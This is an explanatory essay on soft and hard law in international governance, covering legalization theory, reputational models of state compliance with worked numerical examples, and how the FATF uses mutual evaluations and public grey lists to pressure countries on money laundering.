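# Soft Law and Hard Law in International Governance: When Reputational Costs Secure Compliance

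## What are soft law and hard law, and why do states choose each?

Hard law consists of legally binding international obligations, usually in treaties. Soft law consists of written international rules or promises that are not legally binding but still create expectations about conduct. Examples of soft law include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Basel accords on banking regulation and the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Ministers set up the FATF, an intergovernmental body, in 1989, and its remit now covers money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

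The FATF calls its standards "Recommendations", and ministers wrote into its *Mandate* (2019) that the document "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". A government that ignores a recommendation breaks no international law unless a treaty or a UN Security Council resolution requires the same thing. Yet in the same Mandate the member governments promise to implement the Recommendations fully and to undergo mutual evaluations, a peer review whose results the FATF publishes. In a ministerial declaration, the FATF (2024) counted 40 members, compared with more than 200 jurisdictions in its global network, all of which have committed to the same standards and system of review. Why would so many governments accept duties that no court can enforce, and why did the governments that wrote the rules not write a treaty?

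### What makes a text binding

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and apply treaties, defines a treaty partly as an agreement "governed by international law". Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, point out that this definition is circular because international law includes treaties. In practice, lawyers consider an agreement a treaty if the states involved meant to bind themselves.

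The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, is now working on non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented its drafting committee's definition as of June 2026. The definition covers written agreements between states, international organisations or both that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. A clause that disclaims legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that the participants meant the agreement to be non-binding, but the rest of the text may contradict it. A title such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle whether an agreement is binding.

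The status of a text with no such clause is less clear. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) described a working presumption that significant agreements between states are binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Some members of Fife's committee opposed drawing any inference from the absence of such a clause.

When a promise is binding, general rules of international law apply to a breach. The injured state can make a legal claim, demand reparation and, within limits of proportionality, take measures of its own against the offender. The offender has to argue from the text, its purpose and the recognised exceptions, and can't simply say that its preferences have changed. Under a non-binding instrument, a disappointed state has only moral argument and political remedies. Abbott and colleagues left open whether this difference matters much in practice where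 no court can rule on the treaty, though they noted that states word their agreements with great care, as if it did.

### Degrees of hardness

Abbott and colleagues treat hardness as a matter of degree, along three dimensions that can vary independently:

- Obligation: how far the rule legally binds the states that accept it.
- Precision: how clearly the rule specifies the conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
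- Delegation: how much authority states give to third parties, such as courts or international organisations, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five authors, write the results in shorthand. A capital letter (O, P or D) stands for a high level, a lower-case letter for a moderate one, and a dash for a low, though not necessarily zero, level. The hardest law, which is high on all three, is {O,P,D}. A court with real power to decide cases gets a D, a body that monitors states and gathers information gets a d, and a forum where members only consult gets a dash.

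The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, scored {O,P,D} in 2000 because it is a binding treaty with detailed rules, and a tribunal could rule on disputes under it. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is {O,P,-} because it is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is {-,p,-}. Its signatories specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty, worded it with moderate precision and delegated little authority.

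The FATF's standards come out as {-,P,d}. Obligation is low, for the reasons already given. Precision is high: the FATF (2012) set out 40 numbered recommendations and attached interpretive notes to some of them. Delegation is moderate, since the FATF organises evaluations and publicly identifies countries with serious deficiencies, but it has no court, and its plenary of member governments decides by consensus. (A country outside the membership might reasonably see more delegation here than a member does, because the body that judges it is one in which it has no vote.)

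Abbott and colleagues put Agenda 21, the sustainable development plan that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, in the same category of low obligation, high precision and moderate delegation. But banks do not turn away customers because the customers' governments have fallen behind on Agenda 21, so the coding does not capture whatever gives the FATF its force. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left effects out of their definition so that researchers could ask separately whether harder law produces more compliance. Finnemore and Toope object more broadly that the scheme takes a narrow view of law, as Picciotto notes in *Law & Construction of Corporate Capitalism*.

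Guzman and Meyer use a simpler test, bindingness alone. They define soft law as non-binding promises that create expectations about future conduct and non-binding statements that shape how states understand binding rules. The two approaches classify some texts differently, such as the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a treaty whose substantive commitments were mostly general exhortation. Abbott and colleagues code it as binding but imprecise and weak in delegation, {O,-,-}, which puts it among the softer forms. For Guzman and Meyer it is hard law because it is binding. An older definition, from Gruchalla-Wesierski's *A Framework for Understanding "Soft Law"*, would also class the convention as soft, since it depends on how much discretion a text leaves to the state and covers both legal and non-legal instruments.

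Bindingness is the more useful test for studying compliance because it separates legal status from precision, monitoring and penalties, so researchers can see which of them leads states to comply.

The lower boundary of soft law is harder to define. Thuerer (2009), in *Soft Law*, places it above policy statements and below law in the strict sense, which leaves many cases unclear. President Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the United States never ratified it, and in 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not seek ratification. Reagan still promised to observe the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides kept to them for several years. Guzman and Meyer are unsure whether to call that promise soft law or politics. They prefer to think of a spectrum, on which commitments become less like soft law as they weaken.

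### Bindingness and enforcement

Although treaties are binding, they normally provide for no sanctions, according to Guzman and Meyer, and any sanctions they do include are often mild and forward-looking only. For example, a state that wins a case at the World Trade Organization may suspend trade concessions to the loser, such as by raising tariffs, but only up to the level of the harm and only to end the violation, and it gets nothing for past losses. Guzman, writing alone, treats treaty form, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as separate tools for making a promise credible, and notes that states routinely leave them out.

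| | Little or no material penalty | Heavy material penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights: a committee reviews reports, but other states are unlikely to retaliate against a breach | World Trade Organization agreements: the winner of a dispute may suspend trade concessions |
| **Non-binding** | Forest Principles of 1992: only moral argument and political remedies | FATF standards: the FATF calls on governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea |

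The Covenant's place in the table follows from what it protects. If one government starts punishing people under retroactive criminal laws, other governments are very unlikely to do the same to their own citizens in response, and the offender would not care if they did.

The FATF entry is unusual because the FATF's recommendations bind no state but can still do one great harm. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) carried a notice from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, which told American financial institutions that the FATF was still calling for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and advised them to consider its position when reviewing their obligations and risk policies. Governments and banks, not the FATF, confiscate assets and close accounts, and they do so under their own laws and for their own reasons. Iran and North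 Korea are also under sanctions on other grounds, however, so their troubles are a poor measure of how much harm an FATF listing does by itself.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches a rule, whether or not the rule caused it. Effectiveness is how far a rule changes conduct or reduces the problem it was made for. Abbott and colleagues use a driving example to make a point about precision, but it also shows this difference. If drivers on a road normally go 50 miles per hour, a new limit of 55 gets perfect compliance and changes nothing. A sign that reads "drive slowly" may do more, if drivers take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed. Extending the example, a limit of 30 that brings everyone down to 35 gets no compliance but makes the road much safer.

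High compliance with a treaty may therefore show only that states promised what they were going to do anyway. In money laundering, the gap is instead between law and practice, because a country can pass every law that the Recommendations call for and never prosecute anyone. The FATF's evaluators look at both, and the Mandate distinguishes "technical compliance" from the effectiveness of a country's system.

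### Why states choose soft law

Guzman and Meyer start from contract law. Two companies that have bargained hard over an important deal nearly always want an enforceable contract, because it is worth more to both. It would be surprising, they write, to find General Motors relying on unenforceable agreements with its main suppliers. Yet governments constantly rely on unenforceable agreements, even on matters of great importance to them. Guzman and Meyer doubt that any single theory can explain why, so they offer four theories.

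**Coordination.** Sometimes states only need to settle on a common procedure, and the agreement is then largely self-enforcing because nobody has a reason to cheat. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, for example, harmonises how its members (27 when Guzman and Meyer wrote) inspect ships for safety and pollution. A treaty would work equally well in such cases, so Guzman and Meyer call this the least significant of their explanations. The choice between the two may depend on small conveniences. In the United States, a binding agreement must be cleared by several government agencies, while specialist officials can conclude a non-binding one without that clearance.

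States may choose soft law to limit the losses that follow a violation. Breaking a treaty hurts a state more than breaking a non-binding promise, mainly because a treaty is a more solemn pledge and breaking it does more damage to the state's reputation. That deters violations. But unlike court-ordered damages, which transfer money from one company to another, a state's lost reputation benefits nobody, and retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates. Governments therefore have to weigh the violations a treaty would prevent against the extra damage from the violations it would not prevent.

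Guzman and Meyer make the argument in words, but a line of algebra captures it. Let *a* be the chance that a treaty would turn a violation into compliance, and *G* the joint gain when it does. Let *b* be the chance of a violation even under a treaty, and *L* the extra joint loss from the heavier penalty. The treaty is the better choice when

*aG* > *bL*.

If *a* is 10 per cent, *G* is 50, *b* is 20 per cent and *L* is 30, the treaty brings an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 6, so the parties do better with soft law. If *b* were 10 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 3 and the parties would do better with the treaty. Where the parties would comply under either form, the choice makes no difference.

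This theory fits the FATF badly. It assumes that breaking a softer rule brings a lighter penalty, other things being equal, but banks and foreign governments can penalize noncompliance with FATF rules heavily whatever the rules' legal status. Something else must explain why the FATF's members avoided a treaty.

**Easier amendment.** Rules go out of date, and where every party has to agree to a change, any one of them can block it. Guzman and Meyer don't think that soft law is formally easier to amend than a treaty. Their point is that it is cheaper to break, so a state with a strong interest in the subject can openly depart from the old rule and see whether the others follow. They call this the delegation theory, meaning that states leave the updating of a rule to one leading state or a small group. (Delegation in Abbott's sense, to a court or an organisation, is a different thing.)

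Their example is nuclear trade with India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting states, formed in response to India's nuclear explosion of 1974, and its non-binding guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal to permit such trade without going to the group first. Congress changed American law in December 2006. Other members objected strongly, but the group agreed to allow the trade in September 2008.

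The example also shows the drawbacks of a low penalty for breaking a rule. It helps states that want to cheat as well as those that want to reform the rule, and the other parties may accept a change that leaves them worse off because the leading state has made clear it won't return to the old rule. Guzman and Meyer expect states to accept these drawbacks when they are unsure whether the current rule will suit future conditions and whether they could renegotiate it, and when there is an obvious leader for the rest to follow.

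**Non-binding interpretation of binding rules.** A rule normally binds a state only if the state consents to it, so reluctant states can insist on vague treaty language. Governments that want more precise rules can accept the vague treaty and set up a tribunal or organisation to interpret it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that a third state may use force in collective self-defence only after an armed attack on the state it is defending. The ruling bound only those two countries, and only in that dispute, but lawyers now generally treat it as part of the law on self-defence. Guzman and Meyer call such pronouncements "international common law". States that create an interpreter lose some control, since it may go further than they wished and drive other states out of the regime.

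The FATF shares features with both of these last two. Its forty members adopt standards that are then used to judge some 200 jurisdictions, so they avoid needing universal consent, much as the founders of a tribunal do. However, the standards are mostly free-standing and do not interpret a treaty. The members can also revise them without ratification. The FATF (2026) listed updated standards among the outcomes of its June 2026 plenary, including a humanitarian exemption from UN sanctions resolutions.

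Abbott and Snidal add reasons for choosing soft law that have more to do with bargaining. Hard agreements take more work to negotiate, and governments with different interests can often agree on a softer text when a precise and binding one would divide them. Soft law also limits national sovereignty less, especially when the hard alternative includes an outside tribunal. It helps when governments can't foresee how a rule will turn out, because they can learn from a loose commitment before they tighten it. The ozone regime developed in roughly this way, from the vague convention of 1985 to the detailed Montreal Protocol two years later.

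Guzman and Meyer would qualify some of this. Ratification is a real obstacle in the United States, where a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but an American president can often use other kinds of binding agreement, and many governments face no independent legislature. Flexibility also does not clearly reduce a state's risk, since it gives every other party the same freedom to abandon the agreement.

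Guzman and Meyer see another advantage to soft law, and it may be the most important one for the FATF. A government that would refuse a demanding rule in a treaty may accept it in a non-binding text. They agree with the legal scholar Kal Raustiala that soft law can therefore change behaviour more than a treaty would, even though a binding promise puts more pressure on states to comply when the content is the same.

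### The objection that soft law is not law

Some international lawyers reject the category of soft law. In a passage that Guzman and Meyer quote, Prosper Weil wrote in 1983 that such obligations are "simply not law at all". Raustiala has called the idea of soft law incoherent, arguing that an agreement is either binding or it isn't, and that states can choose which.

Guzman and Meyer answer by pointing to the rulings of international courts. A ruling binds at most the parties to the case, yet everyone accepts that it matters to others too. A strict division between law and non-law cannot account for this, so critics must either stop treating such rulings as law or admit that a non-binding text can have legal consequences. Fife's committee allowed for the same idea by including the words "as such". A non-binding agreement creates no obligations by itself, but it may, for example, count as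 evidence of how the parties to a treaty understand that treaty.

The reply works well for court rulings and less well for agreements, which were Raustiala's main target, as Guzman and Meyer concede. On agreements, they argue that officials often leave it unclear whether a minor text is binding, so legal status comes in degrees. That argument doesn't apply to the FATF, whose ministers were clear on this point. A country that ignores the Recommendations will face the same banks and foreign regulators even if a lawyer who sides with Weil calls them politics rather than law.

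## How can fear of a bad reputation change a state's decision?

In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) assumes that states are rational, care only about their own interests and see no value in compliance for its own sake, and asks whether they would still have reason to follow international rules. He leaves aside other reasons governments may keep inconvenient promises, such as principle or their officials' habit of following rules. He writes mostly about treaties but thinks an almost identical argument applies to agreements that are not formal treaties, which would include soft law.

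### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

Guzman's later book, *How International Law Works* (2008), gives three reasons why a selfish state might comply. The political scientist Alexander Thompson explains them and their limits in *The rational enforcement of international law* (2009).

Reciprocity is the fear that if a state breaks its promise, other states will stop keeping theirs. It works when two countries have cut tariffs on each other's goods and either can raise them again. It fails where the other parties can't exclude the violator from the benefits, or where copying the breach makes no sense, as with human rights. Money laundering looks similar, since a government has little to gain from letting criminals use its banks just because its neighbour does.

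Retaliation is punishment that also hurts the state imposing it, such as trade sanctions or military action. Threats to retaliate are therefore often hard to believe. When a breach harms many states, each would also rather let another state retaliate.

Guzman relies most on reputation. States that see a breach expect the violator to commit more, so they offer it worse terms in future or decline to deal with it. They lose nothing by doing this, because they are only protecting themselves.

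The political scientist George Downs and the mathematician Michael Jones insist on separating reputation from other reasons to comply, such as fear of retaliation. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), they note that researchers who find states cooperating tend to credit reputation and then recommend more transparency, since publicity should make a bad reputation more damaging. That advice is wrong if the states cooperated because they feared retaliation by the victim.

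### A simple model

The model below is illustrative and its numbers are invented. A government is tempted to break a rule. It gains at once, but if others find out, it loses something in every later year. It complies when the gain is smaller than the expected loss:

*B* < *q* × (*R* + *M*) × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ)

- *B* is the gain from the breach.
- *q* is the chance that others detect it.
- *R* is the reputational loss in each later year, from deals that the government loses or gets on worse terms because others now expect worse conduct.
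- *M* is the market penalty in each later year, in lost trade, finance, supplies or customers.
- *δ* (delta) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a loss next year compared with the same loss today. At 0.9, a loss of 10 next year counts as 9.
- *T* is the number of years the government cares about.

Suppose the gain is 10, the chance of detection is 0.5, the reputational loss is 4 a year and the discount factor is 0.9. The last bracket in the formula is the sum of the weights for the years counted. Over two years, this sum is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and over an infinite number of years it is 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9.

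| Years the government cares about | Reputational loss a year | Market penalty a year | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 × 9 = 18 | Complies |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 × 5.13 = 10.3 | Complies |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 × 1.71 = 3.4 | Breaches |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 × 12 × 1.71 = 10.3 | Complies |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 × 12 × 0.9 = 5.4 | Breaches |

A government that fears only for its reputation has to look eight years ahead before the losses from breaching outweigh the gain. With a market penalty of 8 a year, looking two years ahead is just enough. If the chance of detection fell to 48 per cent, the government would go back to breaching. Whether a real grey-listing costs a country that much relative to its gain from lax enforcement is an empirical question.

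The formula has no term for whether the rule is legally binding. Legal form matters only if it changes one of the quantities. For example, a treaty could raise *R* by being more solemn, or raise *M* by including a right to suspend trade concessions.

### What other states expected

The example treats the reputational loss as a fixed amount. In Guzman's own model, the loss depends on whether the state's conduct surprises other states. If Iceland and Lesotho promised not to invade each other, keeping the promise would not improve either state's reputation, because neither was going to invade anyway. A country in the middle of a civil war would not damage its reputation by neglecting an environmental treaty, since everyone could see that parts of the country were too dangerous for inspectors.

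In most cases, which lie between these extremes, other states have some idea of how much a government will give up to keep its word. Suppose they expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as it loses no more than 12 units by doing so, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only if it loses no more than 6. Now suppose complying would mean a loss of 10. If the trusted state breaches, it surprises the others and its reputation suffers. The distrusted state's reputation stays the same if it breaches, because the others expected that, and improves if it complies.

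Reputation therefore affects states least when others already distrust them, and not at all when the temptation to breach is so strong that everyone expects it. Guzman accepts this, writing that reputation operates "at the margin" and that stronger motives can outweigh it. Thompson thinks this is a rather pessimistic result for a theory meant to explain why states so often comply.

Accused governments can also argue back. Morse and Pratt (2019) studied how Sweden and Israel responded to accusations that they had broken international rules against torture. In their account, a government first denies the allegation or presents the violation as an accident. It then tries to persuade its audience that it won't happen again, for example by playing down its seriousness or promising again to follow the rules. So *q* should be the chance that others both detect a breach and draw the damaging conclusion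 from it. A published verdict from a body that other governments trust would leave the accused less room to argue.

### Governments and their successors

The legal scholar Rachel Brewster objects that Guzman treats the state as if it were a single, very long-lived person. In *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009), she writes that governments, which hold office for a limited time, decide whether to comply. A government whose term ends in two years will count only the losses from those two years, even if the country's losses continue for decades.

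The horizon also changes over time. An American president may care more about the country's reputation in the first year in office than in a re-election year. Political parties outlive their leaders, but they also have elections to win. A dictator who feels safe may plan for decades, but may not plan beyond the month when facing an uprising. Leaders who stay in office for a long time may not have expected to. Gerhard Schröder was Chancellor of Germany from 1998 to 2005, which is roughly the horizon that the government in the example needs, but most commentators expected him to lose the 2002 election. He could hardly have made decisions on the assumption that he would still be in office in 2005.

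Brewster also objects that other governments can see when a country changes its leaders, and may not hold the old government's conduct against the new one. Her example is the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged the reputation of the United States. If foreign governments blamed the administration's views, the next president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed the voters, repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents great freedom in foreign affairs, repair might take a constitutional change or a long record of good conduct.

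Quick repair of a reputation weakens deterrence even for a government that cares about the distant future. If the reputational loss in the example ends after four years because a successor restores the country's reputation, the expected loss falls from 18 to 6.2 and the government breaches. Brewster points out that a reputation that belongs to the state and hardly changes also gives a government little reason to comply, because no single government can do much to improve or damage it.

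These are strong objections to relying on reputation alone, but they have less force against a market penalty that arrives while the government responsible is still in office.

### How far a bad name spreads

Downs and Jones doubt that a breach damages a state's standing in every field at once, though a breach that did would hurt the state badly. States keep some kinds of promises much better than others, and their partners would be foolish to ignore this. When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States had paid its NATO bills but was behind on its UN dues. Officials at each organisation planned around the American payment record there and had little interest in an average of the two.

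Their explanation begins with the cost of compliance, which rises and falls. A recession, for instance, may make it harder for a government to repay its loans or resist calls for tariffs, and have quite a different effect on its pesticide controls. When a state breaks an agreement, others therefore have reason to trust it less only in agreements that meet two conditions:

- The same or similar shocks affect the cost of complying with them.
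- The violator values them no more than the agreement it broke.

The second condition explains why small failures often do little harm. When a few Haitian security men turned back American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission, an American official reportedly called it a blow to the country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone felt a need to reassure Germany, which knew that the United States valued German defence far more than the mission in Haiti. Similarly, members of the Atlantic alliance quarrelled over bananas while acting together against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia.

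Downs and Jones conclude that reputation supports compliance most in trade and security, where the same shocks affect many agreements, and least in environmental regulation and human rights. In trade and alliances, reputation also protects powerful states best, because their partners value the relationship most and would be most reluctant to cheat. Small and developing countries get less protection and tend to suffer more for their own breaches. New states and new regimes are also more exposed until they have built separate records in different fields.

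In his book, Guzman responds to this argument and accepts that reputations can be partly separate. Brewster reports that Guzman compares the damage from a breach to ripples on a lake, which spread from the point of impact but weaken with distance. Even so, this wider damage would not be enough to change the decision of the short-sighted government in the example. If a breach costs 4 a year in its own field, 2 in the nearest field, 1 in the next and so on, the total approaches 8 a year, and the expected loss over two years is only 6.8.

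Guzman replies more convincingly that separate reputations can strengthen the pressure to comply in the fields a government cares about. If only trade policy affects a country's reputation in trade, each trade decision affects that reputation more, and a government that hopes for more trade deals has more reason to be careful. The pressure is correspondingly weaker in fields that matter little to the government.

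Brewster doubts that a breach in one area must damage a state's reputation in others, even slightly. A Green party that wins power may break a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation but comply with environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. The breach reveals the government's policy preferences but little about its respect for law in general. By contrast, Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that scholars have overlooked some reputational costs. A state that breaks its security commitments looks dangerous as well as unreliable, and other states have responded by forming hostile alliances, building up their own arms and withholding informal cooperation.

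A country's poor record on money laundering can put pressure on its government even if Downs and Jones are right that it will do little harm to the country's fisheries agreements. The banks that see the record are the ones that handle the country's payments, and the record bears directly on the risk they take in doing so. Guzman's argument about separate reputations fits this case well because most governments care about their standing in finance.

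Downs and Jones distinguish reputational penalties, which follow from a loss of trust, from linkage penalties, in which states punish a breach in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another. A state that no longer trusts the violator cuts back cooperation where it expects the next breach to hurt it, while a state that wants to coerce the violator cuts back where doing so will hurt the violator most, as with the sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement with the UN on weapons inspections. Similarly, a bank that turns away customers because it fears handling dirty money is reacting to a reputation, but a government that orders its banks to turn them away to force another country to change its laws is using coercion. Both belong under *M* in the model, but coercion needs somebody willing to organise it.

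How widely a bad reputation spreads matters most for public goods, which benefit everybody whether or not they contribute. Guzman is hopeful about these agreements because so many states can withhold their trust from a violator. Brewster replies that doing so would hurt those states too. Under the Kyoto Protocol, developed countries promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Shutting out members that missed their targets would have harmed the climate more than the original breach. She thinks that extra aid or easier targets might do more to keep such countries in, and that fear of a bad record may even discourage states from joining. The threat of exclusion works only if it covers something else that the violator wants and that the other states can withhold without defeating their own purpose. Access to foreign banks may qualify, though Brewster's objection would apply there too if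 exclusion drove payments into channels that nobody supervises.

### Who will do the punishing

Thompson accepts most of the doubts about reputation and concludes that a theory of compliance should rely more on retaliation. Guzman thinks retaliation works poorly when many states are involved, because all of them would gain if one punished the violator, but the state that does so bears the burden. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma and describes conditions under which a state will punish the violator anyway.

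His model has three players: a possible violator, a powerful state that could impose sanctions, and a third state that represents the rest of the world. Sanctions cost the powerful state money or reduce its trade. They also harm it politically if other states oppose them, which may happen if those states suspect it of using law enforcement as a pretext for pursuing its own interests. Suppose the breach does the powerful state 6 units of harm and sanctions would do it 4. It imposes sanctions if other states support it. If their opposition would add 3 units of political harm, sanctions would do it more harm than the breach, 7 units against 6, so it does not impose them. It may also offer other states a deal in return for their support. If the possible violator expects sanctions that would harm it more than compliance would, it doesn't break the rule.

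Thompson gives several reasons why punishing a violation may be worthwhile more often than Guzman supposes. One state may have so much at stake that it gains from enforcement even if no other state helps. It may fear that other states will copy the breach until the whole arrangement collapses. Its own industries or voters may demand action. Punishing a violator can also give it a reputation both for defending the law and for being tough, two reputations that usually conflict. News spreads faster when many states are watching, so this reputational benefit may be largest in the settings where Guzman expects retaliation to fail.

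International institutions make it politically easier to punish a state that breaks a rule. They can clarify an ambiguous rule and establish who has broken it. A punishing state that accepts their delays and public scrutiny also gives others some reason to trust its motives. Institutions may also reduce the material cost. When the United States led the war to reverse Iraq's invasion of Kuwait with the backing of the UN Security Council, other countries contributed money and supplies. Thompson thinks that formal tribunals are best at helping in these ways, but that a weak, informal body can also give states a common judgment to coordinate around. The FATF's published evaluations could provide such a judgment without any treaty.

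The argument is plausible but hard to test. A threat that works never has to be carried out, as Thompson says, so the sanctions researchers can observe come mostly from difficult cases in which threats failed. This is a good reason not to judge sanctions by their visible record, but it also means that sanctions could be rare either because threats work very well or because nobody makes them.

Private gatekeepers largely escape the sanctioners' dilemma. A bank drops a risky customer to avoid losses and trouble with its own regulator. The wider effect on the customer's government is a by-product, and the bank need not care whether that government reforms.

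### A reputation with a price

Brewster's most basic objection is that nobody has measured the reputational loss, so the theory can fit any outcome. In 2002 the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in violation of World Trade Organization law. Guzman's theory is consistent with the breach damaging America's credibility in all its agreements for years, but also with the damage stopping at politically sensitive industries such as steel and textiles. In the illustrative model with an endless horizon, the government complies if *R* is above about 2.2 and breaches if it is below. An analyst who infers *R* from the decision will always find a value that fits, so that value can't explain the decision. Explaining it requires measuring the loss independently.

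A lender cannot foreclose on a country, so whether a government repays its debts depends heavily on what it thinks it would lose by defaulting. The economist William English studied American states that agreed in the 1840s to repay foreign creditors who could not sue them in federal court. Downs and Jones note that reputation is central to his explanation.

In the broadest study, *Reputation and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Michael Tomz (2007) follows lending to governments across three centuries and argues that concern for reputation sustains both lending and repayment. His theory makes testable predictions about how investors treat first-time borrowers and how access to credit changes as a borrower builds up a record. As in Guzman's model, investors raise or lower their opinion of a government when it acts contrary to their expectations. Tomz also tests the main rival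 explanations, that governments repay because they fear military force, trade sanctions or collective retaliation by their creditors. The comparison matters because a government that repays out of fear of a naval blockade could have the same repayment record as one that repays to protect its reputation.

Interest rates give a rough measure of lost trust. A government may pay more because it has defaulted before, or because it has large debts, slow growth or unstable politics. To isolate the effect of past defaults, researchers have to score each country's credit history, find representative data and allow for the other reasons. Catão and Mano did this, and an article published by the IMF (2015) reports that they found larger and longer-lasting premiums than economists had thought. The article concludes that governments' general wish to avoid default is not puzzling.

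However, only part of the extra interest is a charge for bad conduct. Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch studied two centuries of foreign government bonds and found that investors earned about 7 per cent a year after inflation, even counting defaults and major wars. That was around 4 percentage points more than on American or British government bonds. The gap is hard to reconcile with the losses from defaults, so lenders seem to have charged these governments for something beyond expected default. The study also found that governments seldom repudiated a debt outright, and that creditors lost less than half of what they were owed in the median restructuring. Governments that wanted to preserve some of their reputation would be expected to act this way, though they may have had other reasons to settle.

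Debt is also an unusually favourable case for the theory, because a missed payment is easy to see, the lender suffers the loss, and most governments will want to borrow again. Outsiders find it much harder to judge how well a state prosecutes money launderers, so they may depend on somebody else's assessment. According to *Bonds and Brands*, investors who knew little about foreign governments likewise relied on the reputation of the bank that sold the bonds, and they paid more when that bank was famous. On that account, a government's credit depended a good deal on whether a few leading banks would sell its bonds.

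## How does the FATF put pressure on countries?

The pressure comes mostly from the regulators, banks and foreign governments that act on the FATF's findings. The FATF's own secretariat had only 65 staff when Zerden (2022) reviewed the political scientist Julia Morse's book on the FATF's two public lists in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*. Officials from other governments review nearly every country in the world, and a country that does badly may end up on one of the lists. A German bank could hardly find out by itself how well Nepal controls money laundering, but it can read what the FATF publishes.

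### From persuasion to public lists

The G7 group of large industrial democracies created the FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. Accounts differ on the number of founding members. Zerden counts 16, made up of the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries. The FATF issued its first 40 Recommendations in 1990, and for a decade it relied on peer review and persuasion, without publishing a list of uncooperative countries.

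In 2000 the FATF named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", and by the end of 2001 it had named 23. The exercise covered only non-members. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, whose help the FATF wanted in assessing countries, objected that the exercise was coercive and held non-members to a test that members did not face. The FATF added no more names after 2001 and removed the last one, Myanmar, in October 2006.

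The financial crisis led the G20 leaders to revive the idea in 2009, when they asked the FATF for a public list of high-risk jurisdictions. The present system dates from February 2010 and also applies to FATF members. Turkey, for example, was on the grey list when Zerden wrote.

### The mutual evaluation

Under the FATF's 40 Recommendations, governments should criminalise money laundering and terrorist financing, confiscate the proceeds and help foreign investigators. They should also set up a financial intelligence unit, which collects and analyses reports of suspicious transactions. Banks should identify their customers, including the real owners of any company that opens an account. They should also keep records and report anything suspicious. Casinos, estate agents, lawyers and cryptocurrency exchanges have similar duties.

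A mutual evaluation assesses a country's technical compliance and its effectiveness. For technical compliance, assessors check whether the necessary laws and institutions exist, and rate the country on each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as investigating and punishing money launderers, and rate each as high, substantial, moderate or low.

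Planning for an evaluation starts at least 18 months before the FATF's plenary discusses the report. The assessors visit the country, send it drafts and meet its officials to settle disagreements. Under procedures updated in October (FATF, 2024), the plenary then spends three to four hours on each report, working from a list of usually five and at most seven key issues. It changes the proposed text only by consensus, so a government can't easily improve a bad rating by lobbying a few friendly delegations. Even after adoption, the FATF reconsiders a report if at least two delegations or other participating bodies raise the same serious concern about its quality.

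Nine regional bodies evaluate most of the countries outside the FATF. According to the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*, these bodies should in principle follow the same procedures as the FATF or similar ones, as should the IMF and the World Bank when they carry out an assessment.

The fifth round of evaluations began in 2024 under revised rules. The FATF (2022) shortened the cycle to six years and gave countries three years to correct the faults assessors find. Each country now receives a list of "Key Recommended Actions" with its report, so later reviewers can check specific tasks. The FATF (2025) adopted the first two reports of the new round, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025.

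### Which countries go to the review group

Every country has to report on its progress after an evaluation. Those with good results assess themselves, while outside experts analyse the reports of countries with larger gaps. The weakest go to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF committee that manages the listing process. The FATF amended its procedures again in June 2026, but under the October 2024 version any one of these results leads to referral:

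- The country is partially compliant or non-compliant with at least 15 of the 40 Recommendations.
- It has such ratings on at least three of six core Recommendations. These cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorist assets, customer checks, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions.
- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two of them.
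- Its effectiveness is low on at least six outcomes.

A country with excellent laws can still go to the review group. It goes there if assessors find it fully compliant with all 40 Recommendations but rate its effectiveness moderate on seven outcomes and low on two. A country with 14 poor technical ratings, two of them on core Recommendations, does not go there if its effectiveness is low or moderate on only eight outcomes, with no more than five rated low.

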